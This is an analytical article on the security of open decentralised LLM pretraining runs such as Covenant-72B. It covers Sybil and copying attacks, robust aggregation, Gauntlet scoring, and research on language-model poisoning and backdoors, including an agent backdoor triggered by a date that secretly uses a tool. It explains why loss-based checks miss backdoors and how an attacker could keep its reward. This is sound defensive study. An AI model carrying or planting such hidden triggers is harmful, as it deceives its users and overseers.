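Covenant-72B differs from a keyboard model in almost everything that affects poisoning. Lidin and colleagues capped each round at 20 contributors, so a single contributor supplied at least 5% of the average.

| | Phone keyboard | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a round | typically 50 to 5,000 | up to 20 (16.9 on average) |
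| One participant's share | 0.02% to 2% | 5% or more |
| Same participant returns | rarely | potentially every round |
| Expected hardware | one phone | at least eight Nvidia B200 processors |
| Training data | private | public text, assigned to each participant |
| Individual updates | sensitive, sometimes hidden from the server | visible to everyone |
| Reward | none | payment in tokens |

Some of these differences help the defence. Heterogeneity matters much less when everyone trains on random slices of the same text. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) even calls methods for handling heterogeneous data unnecessary in this setting. Anyone can also inspect an update without learning what somebody typed.

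Other differences help attackers, who can read honest updates before submitting their own and return every round to renew a backdoor. Attackers are estimated to control at most 0.01% of phones, but one dishonest participant in a group of 20 makes up 5%, which is 500 times that share. In experiments by Baruch and colleagues, 5% was enough to cut Krum's accuracy by a third. The stakes are limited for now, since the Decentralization Research Center reported in October 2026 that frontier-scale training remains concentrated.

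### Misbehaviour for money

A participant might sabotage the run or plant a backdoor, as in federated learning. Someone who only wants the payment has easier options. They can skip the training and submit made-up numbers or an old update, copy another participant's update from public storage, or register several identities, known as Sybils, to try to collect several payments for one piece of work.

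Participants who idle or copy others mostly waste their slots. If five of 20 participants send zeros, the model moves only three quarters as far as it should. If five participants copy a sixth, the average is as noisy as an average of eight independent updates. Copying is more dangerous when the copied update is malicious, because the copies raise its weight from 5% to 30%.

### Why a limit on attackers means little when identities are cheap

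Most guarantees for robust aggregation assume a limit on $f$, the number of attackers. A trimmed mean with $b = 2$ tolerates two attackers among 20 participants, but if registration is free, one person can exceed that limit by registering three times.

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, trained a digit classifier with ten honest participants, each of whom held images of one digit. An attacker who labelled 1s as 7s made the model misclassify 36% of 1s. Adding a second fake identity, or Sybil, raised this to 96%, because the two identities outweighed the only honest participant who had any 1s. The aggregation rule Multi-Krum failed once Sybils made up more than a third of the participants, even though the researchers gave it the exact number of Sybils.

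The number of independent parties in a run is also hard to determine. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 identities in Covenant-72B and treat this as a lower bound on the number of participants, because a registration can pass to a new owner. But one owner can hold several registrations, so the true number could be lower.

### Looking for Sybils that resemble one another

FoolsGold, the defence that Fung and colleagues propose, needs no limit on $f$. It assumes that Sybils with a common goal send more similar updates than honest participants do. The server adds up each participant's past updates to get a history $H_i$. It then measures the cosine similarity of each pair of histories, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A participant's initial weight is

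$$\alpha_i = 1-\max_{j\ne i}\cos(H_i,H_j)$$

The server first lowers the similarity scores of participants who resemble someone more suspicious than themselves, so that it does not treat an honest participant as a Sybil because of a slight resemblance to one. It then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, and pushes them toward 0 or 1. With the setting used in the experiments, weights below about 0.38 become 0 and weights above about 0.62 become 1.

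Suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.95, and each honest participant's highest similarity to anyone is 0.1. The Sybils start with weights of 0.05 and the honest participants with weights of 0.9. Rescaling changes these to 0.056 and 1, and the final weights are 0 and 1.

FoolsGold stopped an attack by 990 Sybils on ten honest participants. It did worst against a lone attacker because it looks for participants whose updates resemble each other, so Fung and colleagues recommend combining it with another defence. Attackers who know about the test can also make their updates less alike, though this tends to weaken the attack.

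FoolsGold seems better suited to phones than to language-model runs, because it relies on honest participants' updates being different from one another. Fung and colleagues found that it still worked when honest participants drew on the same data, but they only tested this on image classifiers. Copying is a more basic problem, because if one participant copies an honest one every round, their similarity is 1 and FoolsGold gives both zero weight. Upload times could show who submitted first, and the cloud storage that Lidin and colleagues used in 2025 records them.

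### Making identities expensive

An organiser can also make each identity cost money. On Bittensor, the blockchain that Covenant-72B used, the validators who score submissions must put up a deposit, which they can lose for dishonest or faulty work. Participants could be required to put up a deposit too. If a cheat has a 10% chance of losing a $1,000 deposit, cheating costs $100 on average. That should deter someone who would gain $50 by idling, but not a saboteur willing to pay $100. Nor can anyone lose a deposit over a backdoor that nobody detects.

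Gorbunov and colleagues make influence roughly proportional to computing power by requiring newcomers to do work before they are trusted. A newcomer's gradients stay out of the average until randomly chosen participants have checked and approved $T$ of them, and a single missing or wrong result leads to a ban. If an attacker with one computer registers two identities and works for each half the time, each has a $(1/2)^{10}$ chance of surviving when $T = 10$. The attacker can expect about 0.002 trusted identities, compared with one if it had worked honestly for a single identity.

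A banned attacker can return under a new name but has to repeat the probation work. With 20 participants, 10% of them attackers, and two checks per round, getting ten approvals from honest checkers takes about 111 rounds, or about a day and a half at Covenant-72B's pace of 21 minutes a round. Gorbunov and colleagues found that a probation of 1 to 10% of the total training time would have been long enough for the model to recover from the attacks they tested.

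The scheme is presented as a heuristic, without proof that it works. It also fails if attackers hold about half of the computing power. At eight processors per participant, someone with 88 could fill 11 of Covenant-72B's 20 places, which is more than half. That many processors is a lot for an individual but not for a large company.

Payment rules can discourage Sybils too. In the 2025 system, rewards grew with the square of a score, so someone with ten processors would earn more by combining them than by registering ten times. This only deters people who care about the reward.

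### Sparse updates leave a median with little to compare

Covenant-72B's participants compressed their updates with SparseLoCo, a method from Sarfi and colleagues. Each participant divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096, selects the 64 largest changes in each block, rounds each of these to one of four values, and sends only those. It keeps most of the remainder for the next round, when some of those changes may be large enough to send. In a test with eight workers and a 512-million-parameter model, sending about 3% of the values cut each upload from 512 MB to 17 MB. The final loss was 2.70, slightly better than DiLoCo's 2.76.

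Each participant sends 64 of every 4,096 values, or about 1.6%. If 20 participants chose their positions independently at random, a coordinate-wise median would almost certainly leave the model unchanged. Nobody would send a value for 73% of the parameters, one participant would for 23%, and two or more would for 4%. The median of 20 values is zero unless at least ten of them are nonzero, which has a probability of about $1.4\times10^{-13}$ for each parameter. Across 72 billion parameters, the expected number with at least ten nonzero values is 0.01.

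The trimmed mean does little better. With $b = 1$, it drops every value that only one participant sent, which is 74% of all submitted values. With $b = 2$, it drops at least 96%.

In practice, participants' choices probably overlap more than random choices would, because they start from the same model, train on similar text and pick their largest changes. If all 20 chose the same 64 positions, the median would work normally there, and every other value would be zero anyway. But even with the most helpful overlap, at most 128 of the 4,096 parameters in a block can change, or about 3%, because the participants send 1,280 values per block in total and a nonzero median needs at least ten of them at the same position.

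Krum has a different problem. If two updates have no positions in common, their squared distance is the sum of their squared lengths, so Krum favours short updates and would select an idler's update of all zeros. If the server prevents this by scaling every update to length 1, all honest pairs are equally far apart, with a squared distance of 2. With 20 participants and $f = 2$, an honest update's score is the sum of 16 of these distances, or 32. Two Sybils that send the same update each score only 30, because the distance between them is zero, so Krum selects one of them. More overlap would bring honest updates closer together, but identical updates would still have an advantage.

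Limits on length still work, because a sparse update has a length like any other. Covenant-72B relied on a limit of this kind.

### Can robust aggregation and compression be combined?

In *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2025) point out that adding compression to a robust rule without other changes can severely weaken it. One reason is that random compression makes honest participants look different from one another even when their gradients are identical. Suppose each participant sends a random 1 in 64 of its gradient's values, multiplied by 64 so that the compressed gradient is correct on average. The expected squared error is then 63 times the squared length of the gradient. With 20 participants and two attackers, the trimmed mean's guarantee would allow an output that misses the honest average by about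 seven times the gradient's length.

One remedy is for every participant to send values from the same randomly chosen positions in its update, so that the robust aggregation rule compares matching entries. The server also applies momentum to each participant's submissions before using the rule. In tests on image classification, this method was more robust than the previous best one.

It is less clear that this would suit a language-model run. Sarfi and colleagues found that sending randomly chosen values made training slightly worse, while sending the largest ones improved it. At this level of compression, the proof from Gupta and colleagues also requires training steps about 1.5 million times smaller than the usual theoretical limit for gradient descent. Finally, the server has to store $2(n+1)$ numbers for each parameter, or about 6 TB for 20 participants and 72 billion parameters at two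 bytes per number.

### Full updates are too large to exchange

Sending full updates would avoid the problems of sparsity. At two bytes per parameter, one update to a 72-billion-parameter model is 144 GB, and 20 are 2.9 TB. Lidin and colleagues assume that participants can download at 500 megabits per second and upload at 110. At those speeds, uploading one full update would take almost three hours and downloading all 20 would take nearly 13 hours, compared with 20 minutes of training per round.

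The 20 compressed updates total about 39 GB, which would take around ten minutes to download at the connection speed Lidin and colleagues state. They report an average of 70 seconds for the whole exchange, so the real connections may have been faster.

Comparing the updates is much easier than moving them. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) criticises FoolsGold because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of participants, and because the server needs enough memory for all their models. With 20 participants, there are only 190 pairs, and computing all the distances takes about $4\times10^{13}$ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of what one participant does in a round of training. Memory is the more serious problem, since the server would have to hold or repeatedly read 2.9 TB.

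Participants could share the work of aggregation, with each one handling a different part of the model, as in the system of Gorbunov and colleagues. With 20 participants, this would cut each participant's downloads to about 270 GB per round. But each would also have to upload 270 GB, which takes five and a half hours at 110 megabits per second.

Robust aggregation rules can also harm training when nobody attacks. Gorbunov and colleagues found that the coordinate-wise median failed to converge on CIFAR-10 with 16 honest participants. In 2025, Lidin and colleagues chose not to use the more sophisticated methods because many of them add significant overhead or slow convergence.

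### How little poison does a language model need?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents in the pretraining data matters much more than their percentage. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more text for larger models, and tried to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

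Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

In a 2026 experiment by Hu and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter agent sometimes ran the attacker's command even when only 0.0005% of its pretraining text was poisoned. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning, since poisoned models of this size averaged 58.5% and clean ones 58.3%. With more poison, the attack's success rate was about 92%, but this counts an attack as successful if it works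 in any of 32 attempts. A different kind of trigger reached only 10.5% by the same measure.

The figure of 250 is unlikely to apply everywhere. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) derives scaling exponents that differ between regimes, so the amount of poison needed may grow at different rates depending on the conditions.

In an open run, a single participant handles far more text than this kind of attack seems to need. Each participant in Covenant-72B trained on about 11.8 million tokens per round, so 420,000 poisoned tokens would be less than 4% of one participant's work for one round. If everyone took a single step between exchanges, averaging their gradients would be the same as training on one large batch, and the poison should have about the same effect as in an ordinary run. With 30 steps between exchanges and heavy compression, averaging is only roughly equivalent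 to training on one large batch.

The result does not mean that 250 poisoned updates, or any other fixed number, would be enough. Souly and colleagues scattered the documents at random throughout the training of a single model. They did not test averaging, compression, limits on update size, or attackers who alter their updates directly.

Poison can also enter a run without a dishonest participant. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment posted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training corpus. Getting 250 poisoned documents in would take about 190,000 comments, which is feasible with automated commenting, according to the paper. Covenant-72B was trained mainly on DCLM, a dataset drawn entirely from the web archive that the paper studied. If such a dataset contains poison, honest participants will train on it and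 submit honest updates. Robust aggregation is designed to stay close to the honest average, so it would preserve any backdoor the poison created.

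## How do open pretraining runs decide whose updates count?

Medians and Krum compare updates with one another, and they work poorly on updates as sparse as those in Covenant-72B. In the open runs on Bittensor, a validator tests a submission more directly, by applying it to a copy of the shared model and checking whether the copy predicts text better. This requires data that the validator trusts, which is easier to find for a run that trains on public text than for a keyboard company.

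### Earlier rules that rely on trusted data

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, proposed scoring each gradient $v$ by

$$\text{score}(v)=L(G)-L(G-\gamma v)-\rho\|v\|^2$$

where $L(G)$ is the shared model's loss on a few examples that the server holds, $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $\rho$ is a small constant. The first two terms measure how far the gradient would lower the loss. The last term penalises long gradients, because a short faulty gradient does less harm and is easier for honest ones to cancel. The server drops the $b$ gradients with the lowest scores and averages the rest. It picks its test examples only after the gradients arrive, so nobody can tailor a gradient to them.

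Zeno can work even if most participants are faulty, as long as one is honest and $b$ is at least the number of faulty ones. If 19 of 20 are faulty, the server sets $b = 19$ and uses only the best gradient. The convergence proof leaves an error that more rounds don't remove. When $b = f$, this error is proportional to $1/(n-f)$, so it is 18 times as large with 19 faulty participants as with two. Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on CIFAR-10 with 20 workers, and the server scored gradients on just four images. They report that Zeno converged better than the median and Krum when most workers were faulty.

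Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, had the server train on a small clean dataset of its own. This gives it a reference update $u_0$ in every round. The server scales all the participants' updates to the length of $u_0$ and averages them, with more weight for those that point in a similar direction:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\|u_0\|}{\|u_i\|}\,u_i,\qquad T_i=\max\bigl(0,\cos(u_i,u_0)\bigr)$$

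An update that points away from $u_0$ gets no weight. With fewer than 100 clean examples, a digit classifier had an error of 4% even when 60% of participants were malicious and had adapted their attack to the rule. Plain averaging had the same error without an attack. A theorem also covers any number of attackers, but its limit on the error grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of parameters to clean examples. For 10 million parameters and 100 examples, that square root is more than 300, so the experiments are the better evidence.

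FLTrust would take a lot of compute for a large language model, because the server would have to train alongside the participants. To match one participant in Covenant-72B, the server would need eight B200 processors for 20 minutes per round. Measuring a loss takes much less compute, since the validator only has to run the model on a small sample of text.

### How Gauntlet scores a participant

Gauntlet, the scoring system behind both Bittensor runs that averaged updates, resembles Zeno but adds a memory and a test for copying. For a participant $p$ with pseudo-gradient $\Delta_p$, Lidin and colleagues define

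$$\text{LossScore}_p(D)=L(G,D)-L(G-\beta\Delta_p,D)$$

where $D$ is a small sample of training text. The step $\beta$ is smaller than the one used in training, because a single participant's pseudo-gradient is noisier than the average and a full step often makes the loss worse.

LossScores vary a lot from round to round, even for a participant who does the same thing every time. The order of participants within a round is more reliable. The validator therefore picks a few participants at random in each round, ranks them by LossScore on random text, and feeds the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. As with chess ratings, a participant's rating reflects many past comparisons, and the validator doesn't have to compare all participants in every round.

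To catch copying, the validator assigns each participant its own slice of text for the round. Training on some text usually lowers the loss on that text a little more than on other text. The validator keeps a running score

$$\mu_p\leftarrow\gamma\mu_p+(1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\bigl(\text{LossScore}_p(D_p)-\text{LossScore}_p(D_{\text{random}})\bigr)$$

where $D_p$ is the assigned text and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. A participant who did the work gets mostly +1s, so $\mu_p$ rises toward 1. Someone who submits another participant's pseudo-gradient has trained on neither sample. The signs are then about as likely to be negative as positive, and $\mu_p$ stays near zero.

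Checks that need less computation cover more participants. The validator penalises anyone who misses the short upload window, submits nothing or uses the wrong format. To check that participants are training the current model, it also compares two values from each tensor (block of parameters) in their model with its own copy. In the first run, every parameter moved by exactly the learning rate $\alpha$ in each round, so the average difference divided by $\alpha$ roughly indicates how many rounds behind a participant is. A result above 3 counts as a failure. The result can be too low because steps in opposite directions cancel. If parameters moved up and down at random, a copy 14 rounds out of date would score about 2.9 and pass.

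Each failure multiplies $\mu_p$ by 0.75, so five in a row leave about 24% of it. But the penalty helps a participant whose $\mu_p$ is negative, because it moves the score closer to zero.

The final PeerScore is $\mu_p$ times the OpenSkill rating. To set payments, the validator subtracts the lowest PeerScore from everyone's, squares the differences and divides each square by the sum of the squares. The participants with the highest scores form the top group, whose pseudo-gradients go into the average with equal weight.

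Suppose four participants compete for three places, and $\gamma = 0.9$. A and B are honest, but B has slower hardware. C copies A. D has been honest until now but submits a harmful pseudo-gradient in this round. Before the round, $\mu$ was 0.8 for A, B and D and 0.1 for C. The ratings are from after the round.

| Participant | LossScore, random text | LossScore, assigned text | New $\mu$ | Rating | PeerScore | Payment |
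|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.82 | 30 | 24.6 | 45% |
| B | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.82 | 26 | 21.3 | 34% |
| C | 0.020 | 0.019 | −0.01 | 30 | −0.3 | 0% |
| D | −0.300 | −0.310 | 0.62 | 27 | 16.7 | 21% |

The copier gets nothing, although its LossScore on random text is as good as A's. But D keeps its place and a fifth of the payment, because one bad round barely lowers a good record. D's failure on the copying test was also a matter of luck. If its score on assigned text had been −0.290, its $\mu$ would have risen to 0.82 and it would have ranked above B.

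Lidin and colleagues expect poor pseudo-gradients to receive very negative LossScores, so the system could quickly reduce a malicious participant's weight. The expected speed seems optimistic, because the rating only uses the order of the scores. D came last with −0.300, and it would have lost the same amount of rating with −0.001. With more honest participants waiting for a place, D would probably drop out sooner than in this example.

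### Templar-1B

The first run to use Gauntlet trained Templar-1B, a 1.2-billion-parameter model, for 20,000 rounds. The top group had 15 members, and the validators measured the losses of five participants per round. If 30 participants had taken part, the validators would have tested each one every six rounds on average, and each would have had about a one in six chance of going ten rounds untested. The checks that needed little compute covered the whole top group every round, but they can't detect a harmful pseudo-gradient in the right format.

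Lidin and colleagues compared the model against one of the same size that they trained conventionally with AdamW, and against published results for DeMo, the run's compression method.

| Benchmark | Templar-1B | AdamW | DeMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 51.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 |
| PIQA | 71.4 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 59.2 | 58.9 | 55.0 |
| Training tokens | 100–200 billion | 120 billion | 100 billion |

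Templar-1B did as well as the AdamW model, but it may have trained on considerably more text. The organisers couldn't measure how much each participant processed. The target in their script was 400,000 tokens per participant per round, and Gauntlet rewarded participants who processed more. Templar-1B's loss fell faster than the AdamW model's during the first half of training, which suggests that some participants exceeded the target.

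These results show that Gauntlet can select useful work, but they provide little evidence about whether it resists attack. In a controlled simulation with no malicious participants, Gauntlet correctly gave a higher rating to a participant who trained on twice the usual amount of text and a lower rating to one who was three rounds behind. For the live run, Lidin and colleagues report that their limit on update length greatly reduced the impact of Byzantine participants, but they give no figures.

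That limit scaled every submission to the same length. It was necessary because the published algorithm's loss test can't detect an oversized submission. The validator tests only the sign of each entry, so multiplying a pseudo-gradient by a thousand doesn't change its score.

Templar-1B also took only the sign of the final average, so each parameter moved by the same amount in every round. This caps the damage to any one parameter, but it can give a small contribution a large effect. If 14 honest contributions to a parameter add up to +0.01 and an attacker contributes −0.02, the total is negative, and the parameter moves as far in the attacker's direction as it would if all 15 had agreed.

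### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B used Gauntlet at 60 times the scale, with the sparse updates described earlier. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the validator included 16.9 of them in the averaged update. The cap was 20, so the validator usually left places empty rather than accept submissions that had failed its checks or looked poor. About three in ten submissions went unused, but Lidin and colleagues don't report how many were faults, copies, attacks or honest work of low quality.

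They compared the finished model with models from two runs that only approved participants could join, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, and with two models trained in conventional data centres. All scores are percentages, and the prompts contained no worked examples. The last row is the mean of all seven benchmarks, four of which appear here.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Psyche Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
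|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10B | 40B | 72B | 65B | 70B |
| Training tokens | 1T | 1.2T | 1.1T | 1.4T | 2T |
| Where trained | internet, approved | internet, approved | internet, open | data centre | data centre |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
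| Mean of seven | 57.7 | 49.0 | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B is about level with K2 and slightly behind LLaMA-2-70B, which trained on nearly twice as much text. It has a large lead over the two approved runs, but it used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, by the rough measure of parameters times tokens. The data and training recipes also differed, so the lead isn't evidence that open participation produces better models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a fair outside view in *ImportAI 449*, calling it basically a standard model that would have been pleasing in 2023 or 2024 but might seem a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

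### How far can one participant move the average?

Covenant-72B scaled submissions relative to their median length $M$, a form of the clipping described earlier. One of $n$ participants can therefore add at most $M/n$ to the length of the average, which is 5% of $M$ with 20 participants and about 6% with 16.9.

An attacker's share of the actual change can be larger, because honest updates partly cancel or affect different parameters. If 19 honest updates all pointed the same way, their contribution would have length $0.95M$, and an attacker's $0.05M$ would be about a twentieth of that. If they were all at right angles, as they would be if no two changed the same parameters, their contribution would have length only $0.22M$, and the attacker's would be nearly a quarter as long. Real updates probably fall between these extremes.

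The limit therefore prevents the simplest kind of model replacement. It restricts the total length of an update, not its effect on any particular parameter, so it doesn't address the attacks that Bulyan was meant to stop. It also doesn't prevent a participant from pushing the model in the same direction for many rounds. At the average level of participation, Covenant-72B's main phase took roughly 5,500 rounds.

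Scaling greatly reduces the danger from a single oversized submission, but it does nothing about malicious behaviour that the scoring doesn't detect. Lidin and colleagues acknowledged both risks in their 2025 paper.

### Why the loss test misses a backdoor

The loss test has the same weakness as the robustness theorems discussed earlier, because a rare trigger barely affects an average over ordinary text. The validator's small samples make detection even less likely. If the trigger appears in one passage in a million and the validator tests 1,000 passages, there is a 99.9% chance that none of them contains it, in which case the LossScore reflects only the update's effect on ordinary text.

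The copying test doesn't help either, because it checks whether a participant trained on the assigned text but not whether it also trained on something else. Gauntlet deliberately lets participants use extra data, because more data usually makes a better update. Lidin and colleagues contrast this freedom with systems that verify an exact computation, which would leave less room for hidden training. An attacker with enough hardware to do both the honest work and the hidden training could stay in the top group for the whole run and be paid for it.

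Gauntlet is therefore much better suited to stopping freeloaders than saboteurs with a specific goal. Planting a backdoor takes more effort under Gauntlet, because the attacker has to supply useful work or lose its place.

### Has anyone checked these models for backdoors?

Nobody appears to have published a backdoor audit of Templar-1B or Covenant-72B. Lidin and colleagues evaluate Covenant-72B on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. Templar Research's *Checkpoint One*, published while that model was training, described monitoring the run through its loss, benchmark scores and comparisons with K2. These are sensible ways to notice untargeted poisoning, but they would miss most backdoors. The lack of an audit is not evidence that either model has a backdoor.

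*SilentCall* (2026) planted a date-triggered backdoor that made an agent secretly use a tool, and benchmarks didn't detect it. The experiment covered one trigger and two sizes of one model, so it can't establish how often this would happen. Later safety training may not remove a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites work by Anthropic in which a range of safety training methods failed to remove backdoors.

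*SilentCall* recommends tests that put a model under stress and judge what it does as well as what it writes, but leaves open how to build them. It also warns that many people run compressed copies of open models, and whoever makes those copies could add a backdoor. No aggregation rule can address this risk, because the backdoor would be added after training has ended.

The weights and intermediate checkpoints of Covenant-72B are public, so an auditor who found a suspicious behaviour could look for the point in training at which it first appeared. Finding the behaviour without knowing its trigger would be hard.

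Checking updates before they enter the average might be easier than checking the finished model. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studied organisations that fine-tune a language model together by exchanging adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. One attacker could make its neighbours' models refuse any prompt that contained a secret trigger, even though those neighbours never trained on a poisoned example. Without a defence, the attack worked on the neighbours 48–63% of the time. The paper's screening method, CHORUS, cut this to at most 2.2% without needing shared test data or knowledge of the trigger.

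CHORUS came within 0.6 percentage points of a defence that was given the attackers' identities, but it screens adapters for an existing model. A pseudo-gradient from Covenant-72B is a sparse change to a model that is still being pretrained, so a screening method would have to be tested again in that setting.

### Who has to be trusted?

Gauntlet reduces the need to trust participants by giving validators more power. On Bittensor, several validators can score participants, and a consensus procedure combines their scores to set payments. The choice of updates was more centralised, because the validator with the largest deposit supplied both the list of top participants and the location of the checkpoints that newcomers downloaded. Lidin and colleagues say this was for simplicity and that later versions could decentralise both jobs.

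If that validator were dishonest, it could fill the list with its own identities and control the average. A median or trimmed mean would not help, because all the updates it compared would come from the attacker. The deposit discourages such an attack, and the published updates would give other people a chance to notice it. The run also relied on a commercial cloud provider for communication.

Control over the network became an open dispute in 2026. Covenant AI, the company behind the model, announced on 9 April that it was leaving Bittensor. *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), from the cryptocurrency news site The Block, covers the statement by the company's founder, Sam Dare. Bittensor presents its governance as distributed among three people who jointly manage upgrades. Dare said that one of the network's founders, Jacob Steeves, effectively controls this group and makes changes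 whenever he likes. Dare also accused Steeves of suspending token payments to Covenant AI's projects, removing the team's power to moderate its own channels, deprecating its infrastructure, and selling tokens to put pressure on the company.

Steeves replied the next day that he had no power to suspend payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's three projects because they weren't running, which affected payments as anyone else's trades would. He put the sales at less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He also said he had stopped Dare from deleting posts because Dare was removing honest criticism, but had later restored that ability. He said he didn't know what the claim about infrastructure meant, and he did not answer the broader charge that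 he controlled upgrades.

The two accounts of the payments are partly compatible, since a large holder can reduce a project's income by selling its tokens, even without the power to suspend that income. Lower payments would affect security as well as fairness, because honest participants would have less reason to stay, and if they left, an attacker who doesn't care about the money would make up a larger share of each round. The charge about upgrades is harder to judge, because neither report shows who controlled them in practice.

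Dare and Steeves both co-authored the 2025 Gauntlet paper. *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*, an article on the Bittensor community site TAO Daily, clearly sides with Steeves. It reports him saying that he wrote the original mechanism himself and now considered it too limited because it forced everyone to use the same hardware. The article also accuses Covenant AI of selling $10 million worth of tokens as it left. In April, Dare still held the key that gave ownership of Subnet 3, the project's place on the network.

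### What replaced averaging on Subnet 3

Subnet 3 no longer averages updates. It now runs Teutonic, a system in which each participant trains a complete model, starting from the current best one, the "king", and using whatever data and methods they like. A challenger becomes king if it predicts text better than the current king. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a competition that ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026, with 2,163 duels and 203 changes of king.

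In a duel, the evaluator runs both models on the same passages and measures the difference in loss on each. It then resamples these differences 10,000 times to estimate how small the true improvement could plausibly be. The challenger wins only if this estimate exceeds 0.0015. A blockchain value that depends on the submission determines the passages, much as Zeno picks its test examples after the gradients arrive.

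The winning model has 8.6 billion parameters, about an eighth of Covenant-72B's size, and averages 62.3% on 11 benchmarks, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B. The published description doesn't identify the 12 datasets in the evaluation mixture or say whether anyone checked them for benchmark questions.

For backdoors, Teutonic looks riskier than averaging. Under Gauntlet, an attacker controls about a twentieth of each round's average. Under Teutonic, the winner's entire model becomes the new shared model, a result that an attacker in federated learning needs model replacement to achieve. Teutonic has no length limit, and its only check is again a loss test on ordinary text. Later challengers may weaken a backdoor as they continue training, as in the turn-taking experiment of Seddik and colleagues, but no later challenger trains the final winner's model.

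Steeves responded to Covenant AI's exit from Bittensor by proposing to tie ownership of a project to how long its team commits its tokens. Victor reported in *Bittensor This Week* that a long-awaited governance upgrade called Conviction had gone live. It appears to be related to this proposal. The next model planned for Subnet 3 has about 110 billion parameters, and *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* is its untrained starting point. Covenant AI said in April that it would continue working on decentralised training outside Bittensor.

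### Approving participants in advance

INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience avoided part of the problem by restricting who could take part. INTELLECT-1 had up to 14 nodes with eight processors each. At its launch, its organiser, Prime Intellect, named partners such as Hugging Face, Arcee and Hyperbolic. The company also invited anyone to contribute computing power through its platform, so the boundary between approved and open runs is not sharp. Lidin and colleagues nevertheless class the run as limited to approved participants.

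Approving participants makes several defences more effective. An organiser who knows the participants can stop one party from registering more than once, and a banned participant can't easily return under another name. A company that signs up openly also faces the same legal deterrents as a member of a hospital consortium.

Approving participants doesn't make their updates trustworthy. An outsider could break into an approved participant's machines. In a plain average of 14 nodes, each node has a weight of about 7%, more than a participant has in a full round of Covenant-72B. The organiser also becomes a gatekeeper, much like the validator with the largest deposit.

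The two approaches can be combined. An approved run could still score every update with Gauntlet, which would catch broken hardware and idle partners. It could also set a meaningful limit on $f$, which an open run can't do because one person may own several identities. If an organiser is confident that at most two of 20 known partners could be compromised, the organiser has grounds to rely on the guarantee of a rule designed for two attackers. Sparse updates would still be a problem for medians and trimmed means.

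## Can a participant's work be checked by recomputing it?

Gauntlet measures whether an update helps the model, so it can miss a participant who does hidden training alongside the assigned training. Recomputation would expose the hidden training. If the organiser fixes the data, their order and every setting in advance, there is only one correct update, and a validator can repeat the work and compare the results. But repeating all the work doubles the computation.

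### Random audits

A validator can reduce the cost by rechecking only a random sample of steps. If it rechecks a share $v$ of them, the chance of catching at least one of $m$ bad steps is

$$1-(1-v)^m$$

With $v$ at 10%, a single bad step has a 10% chance of detection. A participant in Covenant-72B takes 30 steps per round, and one who faked all of them would have a 96% chance of being caught. Audits are much weaker against short attacks, since two bad steps go undetected 81% of the time. Audits also need a lot of hardware. Rechecking 10% of the work in a full round of Covenant-72B means repeating the work of two of the 20 participants, which would keep 16 B200 processors busy.

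A large penalty can make up for a low chance of detection. Suppose faking a step gains a participant $g$, and an audit that catches it takes back $g$ and imposes a penalty $P$. Cheating then loses money on average if

$$P>\frac{1-v}{v}\,g$$

The penalty has to exceed nine times the gain from cheating if the validator rechecks 10% of steps, and 99 times if it rechecks 1%. If skipping a step saves $5, the penalty has to exceed $45 at a 10% audit rate. A persistent cheat would also gain $45, on average, before an audit first caught it. Expulsion counts toward the penalty if the participant loses future payments, but it may not deter a saboteur who needs only a few steps to do damage.

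Audits also fail if participants know in advance which steps the validator will check, or can change their work after the validator chooses. Participants therefore publish a hash of their work before the validator chooses. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible.

### Participants who check one another

Gorbunov and colleagues designed a system that needs no trusted validator. All participants can access the same public data, and a public random number determines which examples each one uses, so anyone can recompute anyone else's gradient.

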